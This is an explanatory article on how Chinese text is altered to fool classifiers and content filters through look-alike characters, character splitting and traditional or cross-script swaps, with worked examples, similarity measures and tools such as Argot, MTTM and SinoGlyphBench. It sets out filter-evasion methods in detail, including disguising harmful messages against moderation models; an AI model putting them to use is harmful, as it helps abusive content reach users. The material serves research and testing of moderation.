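# Look-Alike Characters, Character Splitting and Script Swaps in Chinese Adversarial Text

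## How are Chinese characters built, and what does a text classifier see?

Adversarial text is writing altered so that a computer program misjudges it while people can still read it. In Chinese, many such alterations change the shapes on the page. A writer can replace a character with another that looks like it (look-alike substitution), write its parts side by side as separate characters (character splitting), or exchange its simplified form for a traditional or variant one (script swap). In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) count all three among the ways to get abusive messages past automatic filters. They also note that Chinese internet users write in altered spellings for ordinary reasons, such as speed or a sense of belonging to a group. Research on the subject runs from *Argot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which presented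 a program that generates such texts, to *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models that moderate Chinese text.

### Strokes, components and layouts

A Chinese character fills one square space and usually stands for one syllable with a meaning of its own. The smallest unit of writing is the stroke, roughly one movement of the pen. Dictionaries sort strokes into five basic types: horizontal, vertical, falling to the left, dotted or falling to the right, and bent. *The Impact of Visual Information in Chinese Characters* (Wu, Stratos and Xu, 2024) reports an average of 11.5 strokes across the 14,648 characters it collected, with a range from 1 to 39. Only 3,500 of those characters are in common use.

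Strokes combine into components, the parts that recur from one character to the next. The character 树 (shù, "tree") has 木 on the left and 对 on the right, which are also characters meaning "wood" and "correct". Wu and colleagues found 2,132 components in their collection, 692 of which appeared only once. A component can contain smaller components. 对 consists of 又 and 寸, so 树 has two or three components, depending on where the analysis stops. About 64 percent of components divide further in this way, according to *Exploring Orthographic Representation in Chinese Handwriting*.

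Dictionaries list each character under one of its components, the radical, and then by the number of remaining strokes. For example, *Word Information* in CNS11643, a Taiwanese government character database, lists 树 under the radical 木 with five further strokes. The most widely recognised system has 214 radicals and goes back to the eighteenth-century Kangxi dictionary. Many papers on adversarial text call every component a radical, but strictly the word means only the component under which a dictionary lists the character.

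How the components are arranged matters as much as which ones are used. 口 ("mouth") and 贝 ("shell") form 员 ("member") when 口 is on top, and 呗 ("to chant") when 口 is on the left. 口 inside 门 ("door") forms 问 ("to ask"). Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The "Dogs' Catching Mice" conjecture in Chinese phonogram processing*, use these characters to illustrate the main layouts, which are top-bottom, left-right and enclosing. Wu and colleagues distinguish eight layouts, including one for characters that do not divide.

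Most characters pair a component that hints at meaning with one that hints at sound. In 烤 (kǎo, "to bake"), 火 means "fire" and 考 is also pronounced kǎo. Jiang and colleagues estimate that over 85 percent of characters with more than one component are built this way. Only 35 to 40 percent of these characters match their sound component in both syllable and tone. One that doesn't is 猜 (cāi, "to guess"), which contains 青 (qīng). Meaning hints are somewhat more reliable. *Reading-Related Skills Associated With Acquisition of Chinese as a Second/Foreign Language* reports a direct link to meaning in about 58 percent of the characters that elementary schools teach. For adversarial text, the reuse of components matters more than the accuracy of the hints, because it produces families of characters that differ only on the left. For example, 青 is also the right-hand side of 清 ("clear"), 精 ("fine")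 and 睛 ("eye").

Chinese also has two main written standards. Mainland China and Singapore mostly use simplified characters, while Taiwan, Hong Kong, Macau and many overseas communities use traditional ones. The simplified 树 has nine strokes and its traditional form 樹 has sixteen, according to Wiktionary's *樹*. The great majority of characters are the same in both standards, according to the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the common encoding for the world's scripts. Where they differ, one simplified form sometimes corresponds to several traditional ones. Some characters also have variant forms, which are different ways of writing what is historically one character, such as 清 and 淸, or 峰 and 峯 ("peak"). The same two components are side by side in 峰 and stacked in 峯.

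### The number behind a character

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode assigns every character a code point, written as "U+" and a number in base 16. For example, 树 is U+6811 and 樹 is U+6A39. Version 17.0 covers 97,680 Chinese characters in its unified set, which Chinese, Japanese and Korean share. The Unicode Consortium's *Introduction* treats a character as an abstract entity and leaves its visible shape, the glyph, to the software that draws it. The number U+6811 doesn't encode that 树 means "tree" or that it has 木 on its left.

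Two characters can therefore look almost the same and have nothing in common as data. The standard example is 士 ("soldier") and 土 ("earth"), which differ only in the length of the lower line. ISO/IEC's *Procedure for the unification and arrangement of CJK ideographs* (2020), part of the international standard that matches Unicode, keeps them apart because they have different histories and meanings. Their Unicode numbers, U+58EB and U+571F, are 460 places apart. Variant forms often have separate numbers because older national standards did so. If one of those standards listed 清 and 淸 separately, the unified standard had to do the same so that text could pass between the systems without loss. Unicode also contains 268 duplicates with exactly the same shape as another character, because a Korean standard had listed some characters once for each pronunciation.

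The numbering mostly follows the Kangxi dictionary, by radical and then by strokes, so neighbours often share a radical, and 清 and 淸 are only thirteen places apart. But a program that compares text only tests whether two numbers are equal, so it treats 清 and 淸 as no more alike than 清 and 马 ("horse"). Wu and colleagues observe that most language models likewise treat each character as an indivisible unit.

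### From a review to a label

A customer who buys an artificial tree might write 这棵树很精美, "This tree is exquisite." To build a program that sorts such reviews into positive and negative, developers train a model on reviews that are already labeled. Meng, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Is Word Segmentation Necessary for Deep Learning of Chinese Representations?*, used 3.6 million reviews from the retailer JD.com. They counted one or two stars as negative and four or five as positive, and left out reviews with three.

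The program begins by cutting the text into units. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a word-based model needs a separate tool, a segmenter, to find the boundaries. A simple segmenter starts at the left, takes the longest string that appears in its dictionary, and repeats from where that string ends. It might cut the review into 这 ("this"), 棵 (a counting word for plants), 树 ("tree"), 很 ("very") and 精美 ("exquisite"). Chinese word boundaries are often debatable. Meng and colleagues give the example of "Yao Ming reaches the final", which one widely used collection of segmented text divides into three words and another into five.

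A character-based model skips this step and takes the review as six characters. On the JD.com reviews, Meng and colleagues found it slightly more accurate than the word-based version (92.05 percent against 91.89), and it also did better on most of their other tests. Their explanation is that most words are rare. In one standard collection of Chinese text, nearly half of the 50,266 distinct words occurred only once, which gives a model little chance to learn them. If a word isn't in the model's vocabulary, the model may see only a generic placeholder. Many newer language models avoid the placeholder by breaking rare characters into bytes.

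Each unit then becomes an embedding, a list of numbers that the model can calculate with. *Automatic Generation of Adversarial Readable Chinese Texts* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the expanded account of Argot, used lists of 300 numbers. These were derived from Chinese Wikipedia with word2vec, a method that gives similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. The numbers for 精美 therefore depend on the sentences people use it in, not on its shape.

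A neural network combines the embeddings and produces a confidence score for each label, such as 0.95 for "positive" and 0.05 for "negative". The program outputs the label with the highest score. An attacker tries to push the correct label's score below another label's.

### Attacks and how researchers score them

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an adversarial example as an input that closely resembles the original but changes the model's prediction to suit the attacker. The attack takes place after training, on a model already in use. For an image, "closely resembles" can mean a small numerical distance between pixels, but for Chinese text, human readers judge the resemblance. Liu and colleagues write the classifier as a function f that assigns a text x the label y. The attacker looks for an altered text x′ that readers still understand to mean the same as x, but for which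 f(x′) ≠ y. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong label, and non-targeted if any wrong label will do. With only two labels, as in the tree review, there is no difference between them.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the system fully, including its structure and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works and may only be able to submit texts and read the answers. NIST calls cases in between gray-box, such as when the attacker knows the model's architecture but not its learned parameters. White-box tests show how a system performs in the worst case, while black-box tests are closer to what an ordinary user of an online service could do.

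The difference shows in how Argot picks the words to alter. In the black-box setting it deletes each word in turn, resubmits the text and records how far the confidence falls. Without 精美 the review breaks off at "This tree is very", and most of the evidence for a positive label has gone. In the white-box setting Argot can calculate the same kind of ranking from the model itself. For a unit i whose embedding consists of the numbers xᵢ₁ to xᵢd, its sensitivity is

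S(xᵢ) = √[(∂f_y/∂xᵢ₁)² + … + (∂f_y/∂xᵢd)²]

where f_y is the confidence in the original label. Each term measures how quickly that confidence changes when one number in the embedding changes slightly. A high total marks a unit worth attacking.

Researchers report the outcome of an attack with two figures. The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts whose predicted label changes as the attacker wanted. The perturbation rate is the share of a text's characters that the attacker altered. Changing one character of the six-character tree review gives a perturbation rate of about 17 percent. The reviews that Liu and colleagues attacked averaged about 80 characters, so a rate of 10 percent means about eight altered characters.

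A success rate means little without the perturbation rate, since anyone can change a label by rewriting the whole text. Papers also calculate the perturbation rate differently. Liu and colleagues average it over successful attacks only, which leaves out texts that were heavily altered without changing the label. Yang and colleagues average it over all their altered texts and keep it below 30 percent to protect readability.

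### English letters and Chinese components

Much of the early work on adversarial text dealt with English, where an attacker can change single letters. Liu and colleagues give the example of "foolish", which stays readable as "folish" or "fo0lish". An attacker can invent as many of these misspellings as the reader will tolerate.

Components can't be edited this freely. If an attacker removes the left-hand component from 池 ("pond"), what remains is 也 ("also"), a real character with another meaning. Many other changes produce a shape that isn't in any dictionary and can't be typed, so it never reaches the classifier. Removing a whole character is even riskier because it can reverse the meaning, as when 不好 ("bad") loses 不 ("not") and becomes 好 ("good"). Splitting has a closer English counterpart, and Liu and colleagues compare it to inserting a space into a word, as in "f oolish". But the pieces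 of a split Chinese character are often characters themselves, with their own meanings and embeddings.

An attacker who alters Chinese characters is therefore choosing from a fixed stock of valid symbols, which makes the result harder to catch with a simple check. A spelling checker can flag "folish" because no such word exists. But 也 ("also") is a valid character, so the checker would need to test whether it makes sense in that position.

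### Three changes to one review

The tree review shows how each change works. All three versions below alter the same character, 树.

| Change | Review | What replaces 树 (U+6811) |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike substitution | 这棵村很精美 | 村 ("village"), U+6751 |
| Character splitting | 这棵木对很精美 | 木 ("wood"), U+6728, and 对 ("correct"), U+5BF9 |
| Script swap | 这棵樹很精美 | 樹 (traditional "tree"), U+6A39 |

村 is 树 without its middle part, 又. The split version could go one level deeper, to 木又寸, as Yang and colleagues write it. The counting word 棵 helps readers by leading them to expect a plant. *SinoGlyphBench* also tests a related method, cross-script substitution, which borrows symbols from other writing systems. For example, 加 ("add") becomes カロ, two Japanese letters that resemble its components 力 and 口.

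An attacker who wanted to change the label would probably target 精美, the word that expresses the praise, rather than the tree. They could replace 精 with its look-alike 睛 ("eye") or split it into the pair 米青. The usual script swap wouldn't work on 精, because the character is the same in simplified and traditional Chinese.

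## What makes two characters look alike, and how is likeness measured?

A reader can mistake 村 ("village") for 树 ("tree") because both have 木 on the left and 寸 on the right. An attack program has to find such pairs among thousands of characters, so it needs a numerical measure of likeness. Wang and Keuleers (2024), in *Simplified Chinese Character Distance Based on Ideographic Description Sequences*, argue that this measure should reflect which components two characters share, how the components are laid out, and where each one sits. For example, 音 ("sound") and 昱 ("bright") both consist of 立 and 日 stacked vertically, and differ only in which one is on top.

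Where a shared component sits also affects how alike two characters look. *Visually and Phonologically Similar Characters in Incorrect Simplified Chinese Words* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2010) compares three characters that contain the same component. 劲 ("strength") looks more like 颈 ("neck"), where that component is also on the left, than like 经 ("to pass through"), where it is on the right. Other similar pairs, such as 士 and 土, don't share a component because they are too simple to divide usefully. 午 ("noon") and 牛 ("cow") differ only in whether one stroke sticks out at the top.

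### Editing one component at a time

Argot, the attack program from 2020, finds look-alikes by taking a character apart and changing one piece. Zhang and colleagues give the procedure in full:

1. Look up the character's components in a public table.
2. Replace each component in turn with every other component on a master list.
3. Delete each component in turn.
4. Add each component from the master list in turn.
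5. After every edit, check whether the new set of components forms a real character. If it doesn't, discard it.
6. Score the remaining characters by how much they look like the original, and keep the one with the highest score.

If the table splits 树 into 木, 又 and 寸, deleting any one of them leaves a real character: 对 ("correct") without 木, 村 without 又, and 权 ("power") without 寸. Replacing 寸 with 土 gives 柽, a tamarisk, and replacing 又 with 亻 gives 柎, an old word for the calyx of a flower. Step 5 removes most other replacements because they don't form real characters. Adding a component reverses a deletion, so a search that starts from 村 can reach 树 by adding 又.

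For the scoring in step 6, Zhang and colleagues built a Siamese network, which is two identical copies of an image-recognition network. One copy receives a picture of the original character and the other a picture of the candidate. Each copy has three layers that detect visual patterns, with 64 detectors in the first and 128 in each of the others. Each of these layers is followed by one that shrinks the result by keeping only the strongest signal from each small area. Each picture becomes a list of numbers, and the program converts the distance between the two lists into a score between 0 and 1. Among the candidates for 树, 村 would probably do best because it keeps both outer edges.

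The network learned from 16,008 pairs of similar characters in a public collection. Zhang and colleagues mention no dissimilar pairs, although a network normally needs both kinds to learn to tell them apart. They asked volunteers to judge whole altered texts but didn't check the network's scores for single characters against human judgment, so it is hard to say how good the scores are.

The search can also miss obvious look-alikes, because it makes only one edit. 比 ("to compare") and 此 ("this") are easy to confuse at a glance. If the table lists 比 as a single piece and 此 as 止 plus 匕, no single replacement, deletion or addition turns 比 into 此. The search treats components as a set and ignores their layout. 木 and 口 form both 杏 ("apricot") and 呆 ("dull"), and the published steps don't specify which of them the check in step 5 should return.

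Comparing pictures solves part of this problem, since a picture includes the layout and the length of every line. But the score then depends on the font, because a code point doesn't fix a character's shape (see the first section). A thin printed typeface and a brush-style one could rank the same candidates differently. Zhang and colleagues don't name the font they used. Liu, Lai and colleagues avoided image processing because a shared component can appear in different sizes and places. Pictures of 员 and 问, for example, overlap little even though both contain 口.

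### Comparing codes

It takes less computation to give every character a short code that describes its appearance and then compare the codes. *Adaptive Immune-based Sound-Shape Code Substitution for Adversarial Chinese Text Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses the eleven-position Sound-Shape Code, which earlier researchers had used to correct errors in Chinese text. The first part of the code covers pronunciation, and the second covers the character's layout, number of strokes and four-corner code. The four-corner code is an older indexing system that assigns a digit from 0 to 9 to the type of stroke in each corner and adds a fifth digit at the end.

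Wang and colleagues give the example of 骛 and 鹜, which are both pronounced wù and have the same upper half. The lower half of 骛 ("to gallop") is 马 ("horse"), and the lower half of 鹜 ("duck") is 鸟 ("bird"). They translate 鹜 as "gallop", which is the meaning of 骛.

| Part of the code | 骛 | 鹜 |
|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation | 5J04 | 5J04 |
| Layout | 2 | 2 |
| Four-corner code | 18127 | 18127 |
| Number of strokes | C (12) | E (14) |

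The program finds the longest unbroken run of symbols that the two sound codes share, then does the same for the two shape codes. The sound codes match in all four symbols. The shape codes, 218127C and 218127E, share the run 218127, which is six of their seven symbols. The program encodes whole words in this way and keeps those with the most similar codes as possible substitutes. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they weigh the sound length against the shape length.

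Using the longest run makes the result depend on where a mismatch falls. Suppose a third character had the shape code 218927C. It would differ from 骛 in one symbol, just as 鹜 does, but the mismatch would be in the middle. The longest shared run would be 218 or 27C, so the length would drop from six to three. The comparison also ignores how far apart two stroke counts are, so a difference between twelve and thirteen strokes counts the same as one between twelve and thirty.

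Wang and colleagues present their pair as an improvement on Argot, which they say replaces 骛 with either 凳 ("stool") for its shape or 物 ("object") for its sound. 凳 is a poor look-alike and shares no component with 骛. A single edit to a character with several components always leaves at least one of them in place, so Argot's published steps would not produce this replacement. The version that Wang and colleagues rebuilt for comparison may have worked differently.

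A larger difficulty is that the code mixes sound with shape. A word can rank high because it looks similar, sounds similar or both, so the effect of appearance can't be isolated from the ranking. *Chinese Adversarial Examples Generation Based on Adaptive Beam Search Algorithm* (Xia and Zhang, 2025) also combines the structure of characters with their pronunciation in one measure. This makes sense for an attacker who wants any readable substitute, but it is less useful for research on look-alikes. The open-source tool *char-similar* (yongzhuo) lets the user choose between shape alone, shape and sound in equal parts, and shape, sound and meaning in equal parts. For the four-corner code, it calculates the fraction of the four corner digits that match. That avoids the problem with broken runs, but one digit still represents everything in a corner.

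### Learning from real mistakes

People often confuse similar characters, and their mistakes are evidence of likeness that doesn't depend on a formula. Researchers who study spelling correction collect similar characters in confusion sets, which are fixed lists of characters that someone might write in place of a given one.

Liu, Lai and colleagues (2010) gathered 621 mistakes in simplified Chinese from senior high schools in China and their entrance examinations. Two native speakers judged the cause of each mistake and linked 83 percent to similar pronunciation and 48 percent to similar appearance, with many linked to both. *Visually and Phonologically Similar Characters in Incorrect Chinese Words* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2011) added four lists of mistakes in traditional Chinese, for a total of about 4,100. The figures were 76 percent for pronunciation and 46 percent for appearance.

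Pronunciation dominates even in handwriting, so the cause can't just be that most people type Chinese by sound and then pick the wrong character from a menu. In the list drawn from essays that seventh and eighth graders in Taipei wrote by hand, the gap was even wider, with 80 percent of the mistakes involving pronunciation and 31 percent involving appearance. The researchers left out miswritten characters that don't exist because they couldn't type them into the computer. This probably lowers the share of visual mistakes, since a missing or extra stroke often produces a shape that isn't a character. The share also depends on who collected the examples. In a book from Taiwan's Ministry of Education, 66 percent of the mistakes involved appearance, and Liu, Lai and colleagues suspect that the editors wanted a balance.

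A list of observed mistakes covers only the characters that someone got wrong. To extend it, the researchers wrote a program that predicts mistakes from Cangjie codes. Cangjie is a method of typing Chinese by shape, with 24 basic elements assigned to the keys. It limits each character to five keys, so its codes leave out some elements. The researchers restored these elements, divided each code into parts and marked every character with one of twelve layouts.

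They then tried three scores. The first counts the elements in the parts that match. The second adds one point if a matching part is in the same place in both characters, and another if the two layouts are also the same. The third adds a measure of overlap between the complete codes:

third score = second score + 10 × D₁ + 5 × D₂, where D = 2|Z| / (|X| + |Y|)

Here |X| and |Y| are the lengths of the two codes, and |Z| is the length of what they share. For D₁ the shared elements must be next to each other, while for D₂ they only need to be in the same order. For example, 相 ("appearance") has the code 木月山, and 泪 ("tear") has the code 水月山. The last two elements stand for 目 ("eye"), which is on the right in both characters. The first score is 2, and the second is 4 because the position and the layout also match. D₁ and D₂ are both 4/6, so the third score is 4 + 6.67 + 3.33 = 14. Liu, Lai and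 colleagues say they chose the weights of 10 and 5 by judgment.

The mistakes provided a test of the measure. For each correct character, the program listed characters similar in sound or shape, about 104 on average out of more than 5,100. In 97 percent of cases, the list included the character the writer had mistakenly used. With only ten suggestions, ranked using counts from web searches, the program found 89 percent of the mistakes related to sound and 80 percent of those related to shape. The measure therefore includes most of the confusions people make, but the test doesn't show that everything else on the list looks similar to a reader.

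Many later researchers used these lists. SIGHAN, an international group for research on Chinese language processing, held spelling-correction contests from 2013 to 2015. For the first, the organizers supplied 700 passages from students' essays, half of them with mistakes, and sets of similar characters from the work of Liu, Lai and colleagues. The sets therefore came from calculation as much as from observation. In *Chinese spelling bakeoff*, a mailing-list message about the contests, Lee (2014) gives some of the real mistakes. One writer used 仗 ("battle") for 丈 (a unit of length) in an idiom about a steep fall. The two characters are pronounced the same, and 仗 contains 丈.

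In *FASPell*, a paper on a spelling checker, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2019) object to fixed sets of this kind. A set needs a cut-off, and every character included counts as equally similar. If the right character falls just below the cut-off, the checker can't suggest it. They also point out that people and machines confuse different characters. They collected 4,575 sentences from video subtitles that a program had misread from the screen. In one, the program read 著名主持人 ("famous host") as 苦名丰持人, mistaking 著 (zhù) for 苦 (kǔ, "bitter") and 主 (zhǔ) for 丰 (fēng, "abundant"). Such a program doesn't sound out the words, so its mistakes are a better source of purely visual look-alikes than students' essays.

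### Counting the edits between two characters

A graded measure avoids the cut-off. One way to build it is to write each character's structure as a string of symbols and count the edits needed to turn one string into the other. Unicode provides layout symbols, such as ⿰ for left to right and ⿱ for top to bottom, which come before the components they arrange. For example, 英 ("blossom") is written as ⿱艹央.

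Wang and Keuleers applied the method to 20,830 characters from a mainland dictionary, breaking them down into 545 basic components and the layout symbols. Inserting or deleting a component or layout symbol adds 1 to the distance between two characters, and substituting one adds 2. 芍 ("peony") is ⿱艹⿹勹丶, where ⿹ means that the first component wraps around the second from the upper right. Changing it to 英 requires replacing ⿹ with 央 and deleting 勹 and 丶, so the distance is 4. 杏 and 呆, which have the same components in the opposite order, are 2 apart. So are the variants 峰 and 峯 ("peak"), which differ only in layout. Simply counting shared components would make the characters in each of these last two pairs identical.

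The raw distance favors short strings. 鬰 ("lush") takes 26 symbols to describe, 匕 ("spoon") takes 3, and 礬 ("alum") takes 18. The distance from 鬰 is 23 to 匕 and 24 to 礬, even though 鬰 has far more in common with 礬. Wang and Keuleers therefore divide each distance by its largest possible value, which is the sum of the two lengths. This gives 23/29 = 0.79 for 匕 and 24/44 = 0.55 for 礬, where a lower number means a closer match.

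This distance can miss differences in where components sit. If 树 ("tree") is ⿰木⿰又寸, deleting two symbols can give 村, 权 or 对, so all three are at a distance of 2/8 = 0.25 from it. But 村 keeps both edges of 树, while 对 lacks the whole left side. Wang and Keuleers acknowledge a similar problem with 呆, which is equally far from 宋 (a surname) and 告 ("to sue"). 宋 shares the 木 at the bottom of 呆, whereas 告 has 口 at the bottom instead of the top. They think 告 should count as less similar.

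Methods that stop at components also have difficulty with simple characters, because if 午 and 牛 are both basic components, they are just two different symbols. Hong and colleagues avoid this by describing characters down to the single stroke. 午 becomes ⿱⿰丿一⿻一丨 and 牛 becomes ⿻⿰丿一⿻一丨, where ⿻ means that two parts overlap. Only the first of the seven symbols differs. Hong and colleagues count each edit as 1, divide the total by the length of the longer string and subtract the result from 1, so the similarity is 1 − 1/7 = 0.857. 田 ("field") and 由 ("from") have nine symbols each and also differ in one, which gives 0.889. The strings don't record how long a stroke is, so 士 and 土, which have the same strokes in the same arrangement, could get identical descriptions.

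These strings flatten a tree in which the whole character branches into components and the components branch into strokes. Hong and colleagues tried comparing the trees directly, which seems more faithful to the structure, but it took much more computation and made no significant difference to how well their program corrected spelling.

None of these distances accounts for whether a reader knows the character. The search from 树 led to 柽 and 柎 as well as 村, and the nearest neighbors of 鬰 in Wang and Keuleers's results include 爩 and 鬯, which few people could read. The dictionary they used has almost six times as many characters as are in common use. Liu, Lai and colleagues largely avoided this problem by limiting their program to about 5,000 common characters. Such a filter is easy to add to any of the methods.

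### When a look-alike also sounds alike

Chinese characters that look similar often sound similar too. Most characters pair a meaning component with a sound component, so swapping a character for one with the same sound component but a different meaning component may leave the pronunciation unchanged. Characters that share a sound component tend to be hard to find together in dictionaries, which usually list characters by meaning component.

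| Original | Look-alike | What stays the same | Pronunciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 精 ("fine") | 睛 ("eye") | 青, the sound component | jīng, jīng |
| 浩 ("vast") | 皓 ("bright") | 告, the sound component | hào, hào |
| 清 ("clear") | 猜 ("to guess") | 青, the sound component | qīng, cāi |
| 浩 ("vast") | 治 ("to govern") | 氵, the meaning component | hào, zhì |
| 树 ("tree") | 村 ("village") | 木 and 寸 | shù, cūn |
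| 田 ("field") | 由 ("from") | most strokes | tián, yóu |

Liu, Lai and colleagues compare 皓 and 治 with 浩. The two are about equally similar to 浩 in appearance, since each differs from it in one component. But in the word 浩大 ("vast"), the researchers note, 皓 is the more tempting mistake, because 皓大 is pronounced the same way. Characters that share a component don't reliably sound alike, however, as 清 (qīng) and 猜 (cāi) show.

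The collections of mistakes suggest how often similar appearance and similar sound overlap. In the 2011 study, 46 percent of the mistakes involved appearance and 29 percent involved both appearance and sound, so sound played a part in more than six out of ten visual mistakes. In the simplified list alone, the share was nearly three out of four. These figures probably overstate the overlap in adversarial text, because a student who knows how a word sounds is more likely to write a wrong character that sounds right, while a program that ranks pictures of characters doesn't take sound into account.

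Hong and colleagues score likeness in appearance and sound separately. For sound, they compare the two characters' readings in Mandarin, Cantonese, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese and average the results. 田 and 由 score 0.889 for appearance but only 0.090 for sound, so they are alike almost entirely in appearance. 午 and 牛 score 0.857 for appearance and 0.280 for sound.

Argot has separate methods for similar shapes and similar sounds, but some substitutions qualify under both, so their effects aren't fully separated. In the review of the artificial tree, 睛美 looks like 精美 ("exquisite") and is pronounced the same. A reader who recovers the meaning could be relying on the shape, the sound or the rest of the sentence. When 村 replaces 树, the sound doesn't help because the two characters are pronounced differently.

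## How is a character split into its parts?

To split 精 ("fine") into 米青, a program looks up its parts, 米 ("rice") and 青 ("green"), in a decomposition table, which lists characters with their parts. One such table is chaizi (拆字, "splitting characters"), a free text file from an open dictionary project. Argot takes components from chaizi when it searches for look-alikes. *MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses chaizi to split characters. Its program disguises harmful messages and checks whether content filters still catch them.

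The procedure has three steps:

1. Look up the character's parts in the table.
2. Check that every part has its own code point. Without one, nobody can type it.
3. Write the parts next to each other in the order of the table.

The table saves a lot of computation. Wang, Huang and colleagues split an English letter by using an image-comparison tool to search for the pair of letters that looks most like it, such as VV for W. They found that a similar search would take too long in Chinese. Just 3,000 common characters form nine million ordered pairs, and the program would have to compare every pair with the original character.

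Internet users also split characters by hand, though not often. Wang, Huang and colleagues examined 2,000 English and Chinese messages and found 121 in which someone had disguised harmful content. Splitting appeared in 5 percent of these, or about six messages, while 36 percent contained substitutions based on sound.

### What the tables contain

Decomposition tables cover far more characters than most people can read. *Chinese Character Splitting Online* (LDDGO), a web tool that uses data from the open dictionary project, covers more than 17,000 characters and shows up to three splits for each. *Hanzi Chaizi* (Kong, 2018), a programming library built on the chaizi data, covers more than 20,000. *CJK Decomposition Data* (Grover) covers about 75,000 Chinese and Japanese characters.

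These totals don't show how many of the 3,500 characters in common use have a readable split. *SinoGlyphBench* provides the closest figure. It tested 572 distinct altered forms, including some with symbols from other scripts, all chosen by hand by people who could still recognize the original characters. But the benchmark draws on only 980 texts, so other common characters may also have readable splits.

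Tables also differ in where they divide a character. *Multi-Modal Multi-Granularity Tokenizer for Chu Bamboo Slip Scripts* (2024), which deals with ancient Chinese writing, notes that there is no consensus on how to do this. *Seeking Meaning in a Space Made out of Strokes, Radicals, Characters* (2011) describes the process formally as

k → X(κ, κ′)

where k is the character, κ and κ′ are its parts, and X is one of twelve layout symbols. Ten of these symbols take two parts and the other two take three. Repeating the step produces a string of layout symbols, radicals and strokes, and one character can have several such strings. For example, 树 ("tree") could be ⿰木⿰又寸, which divides it into two halves and then divides the right half. It could also be ⿲木又寸, which lines up three parts at once.

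A split text leaves out the layout symbols. *EXECUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2025), a set of tests for language models, represents 晚 ("evening") as ⿰日免, but someone who splits the character writes only 日免. Different characters can therefore have the same split. 员 (⿱口贝) and 呗 (⿰口贝) both become 口贝, and the variants 峰 and 峯 both become 山夆.

### Why left-right characters split best

Splitting changes a character least when its parts are already side by side. 精 becomes 米青, which has the same two shapes in the same order and is just wider. But in 忘 ("to forget"), 亡 ("to die") is above 心 ("heart"). Wang, Huang and colleagues split it as 亡心, which moves 心 from below 亡 to its right. A reader has to notice that the two characters belong together and then imagine them stacked.

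Zhang and colleagues avoid such cases. Argot splits only left-right and semi-enclosed characters, because they expect these splits to confuse readers less. In a semi-enclosed character, one component wraps around part of another. For example, 起 ("to rise") has 走 on the left, with a long stroke extending under 己. Splitting it into 走己 keeps the parts in order and mainly shortens that stroke. This reasoning is less convincing for 问 ("to ask"), which also counts as semi-enclosed, because splitting it into 门口 moves 口 from inside 门 to the right of it.

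The review of the artificial tree, 这棵树很精美, contains all three layouts:

| Character | Layout | Split | Would Argot's rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 这 ("this") | Semi-enclosed | 文辶 | Yes |
| 棵 (counting word) | Left-right | 木果 | Yes |
| 树 ("tree") | Left-right | 木对 | Yes |
| 很 ("very") | Left-right | 彳艮 | Yes |
| 精 ("fine") | Left-right | 米青 | Yes |
| 美 ("beautiful") | Top-bottom | 羊大 | No |

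The layout rule alone doesn't guarantee a readable result. 米 and 青 are everyday characters, but 彳 and 艮 rarely appear alone. In 这, the component 辶 runs down the left side and along the bottom, so 辶文 would be as reasonable as 文辶. Splitting all five permitted characters turns the review into 文辶木果木对彳艮米青美, eleven characters instead of six. Argot would normally change far fewer characters, since it starts with the most important words and stops once the label changes.

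Some characters have no usable split. WordChange, an attack program from 2020, replaced these with homophones, which are much easier to find because Mandarin has far fewer syllables than characters. Besides splitting, Argot tries synonyms, a different character order, look-alikes and similar sounds for each important word.

### Parts that can't stand alone

Many components have a narrower form for the side of a character. 水 ("water") becomes 氵 in 池 ("pond"), and 人 ("person") becomes 亻 in 付 ("to pay"). People don't use 氵 or 亻 as words, but each has its own code point, immediately after that of its full form (U+6C35 for 氵 and U+4EBB for 亻).

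A program can split 池 as 氵也 or as 水也. The first is closer to the original shape, while the second uses characters that people type every day. The two forms of the water component also differ in stroke count, since 水 has four strokes and 氵 has three. *Seeking Meaning in a Space Made out of Strokes, Radicals, Characters* treats such changes as an exception to its rule that a character has as many strokes as its parts combined.

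Unicode also has a separate range for radicals, which Grover includes in his data. This range contains a second 氵, U+2EA1, which looks the same as the first, U+6C35. A filter that searches only for U+6C35 would miss U+2EA1.

Other parts have no standard code point. One is the lower part of 衣 ("clothes"), which also appears in 农 ("farming"), 表 ("surface") and 囊 ("bag"). Kong represents it with a number from the private-use area, a range that Unicode leaves for users to define. This works inside a program, but the part may appear as an empty box on someone else's screen. Kong also keeps a list of characters that the library can't decompose.

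### Splitting more than once

A program can look up each part and split it again. 树 becomes 木对 and then 木又寸. 榭 ("pavilion") becomes 木射 and then 木身寸, which Wang, Huang and colleagues give as an example of a three-part split. Edman and colleagues point out that this can continue until only strokes are left.

Each further round of splitting adds characters and breaks up shapes that a reader might have recognized. *SinoGlyphBench* gives the example of 小肚鸡肠, an idiom for "narrow-minded" that literally means "small belly, chicken guts". The ordinary split is 小月土又鸟肠, which divides 肚 ("belly") and 鸡 ("chicken") but leaves 肠 ("guts") whole. A more thorough split also divides 肠. The right side of 肠 isn't an ordinary character, so the split imitates it with 弓 ("bow") and marks that resemble the remaining strokes. *SinoGlyphBench* calls this "extreme decomposition" and describes the phrase as hard for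 readers to identify.

They cite chaizi as the source of the rules behind this kind of split. Their own catalogue is selective because they wanted to test whether models can read altered text that people can still read. If people can't work out the phrase either, a model's failure is weak evidence of how it compares with a human reader.

### Borrowing symbols from other scripts

Cross-script substitution starts with the same lookup. The program splits 加 into 力口, for example, and then replaces the parts with the Japanese katakana letters カ (*ka*) and ロ (*ro*). 力 and カ look alike because katakana developed from pieces of Chinese characters, and カ comes from 加 itself.

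*SinoGlyphBench* gives two longer examples in the instructions for one of its tests:

| Character | Split | Cross-script form |
|---|---|---|
| 咐 ("to instruct") | 口亻寸 | ロイす |
| 滩 ("beach") | 氵又隹 | ミヌ隹 |

The last form keeps 隹 because not every part has to be replaced. The method works much better for some components than for others, because it depends on other scripts having characters that look like them.

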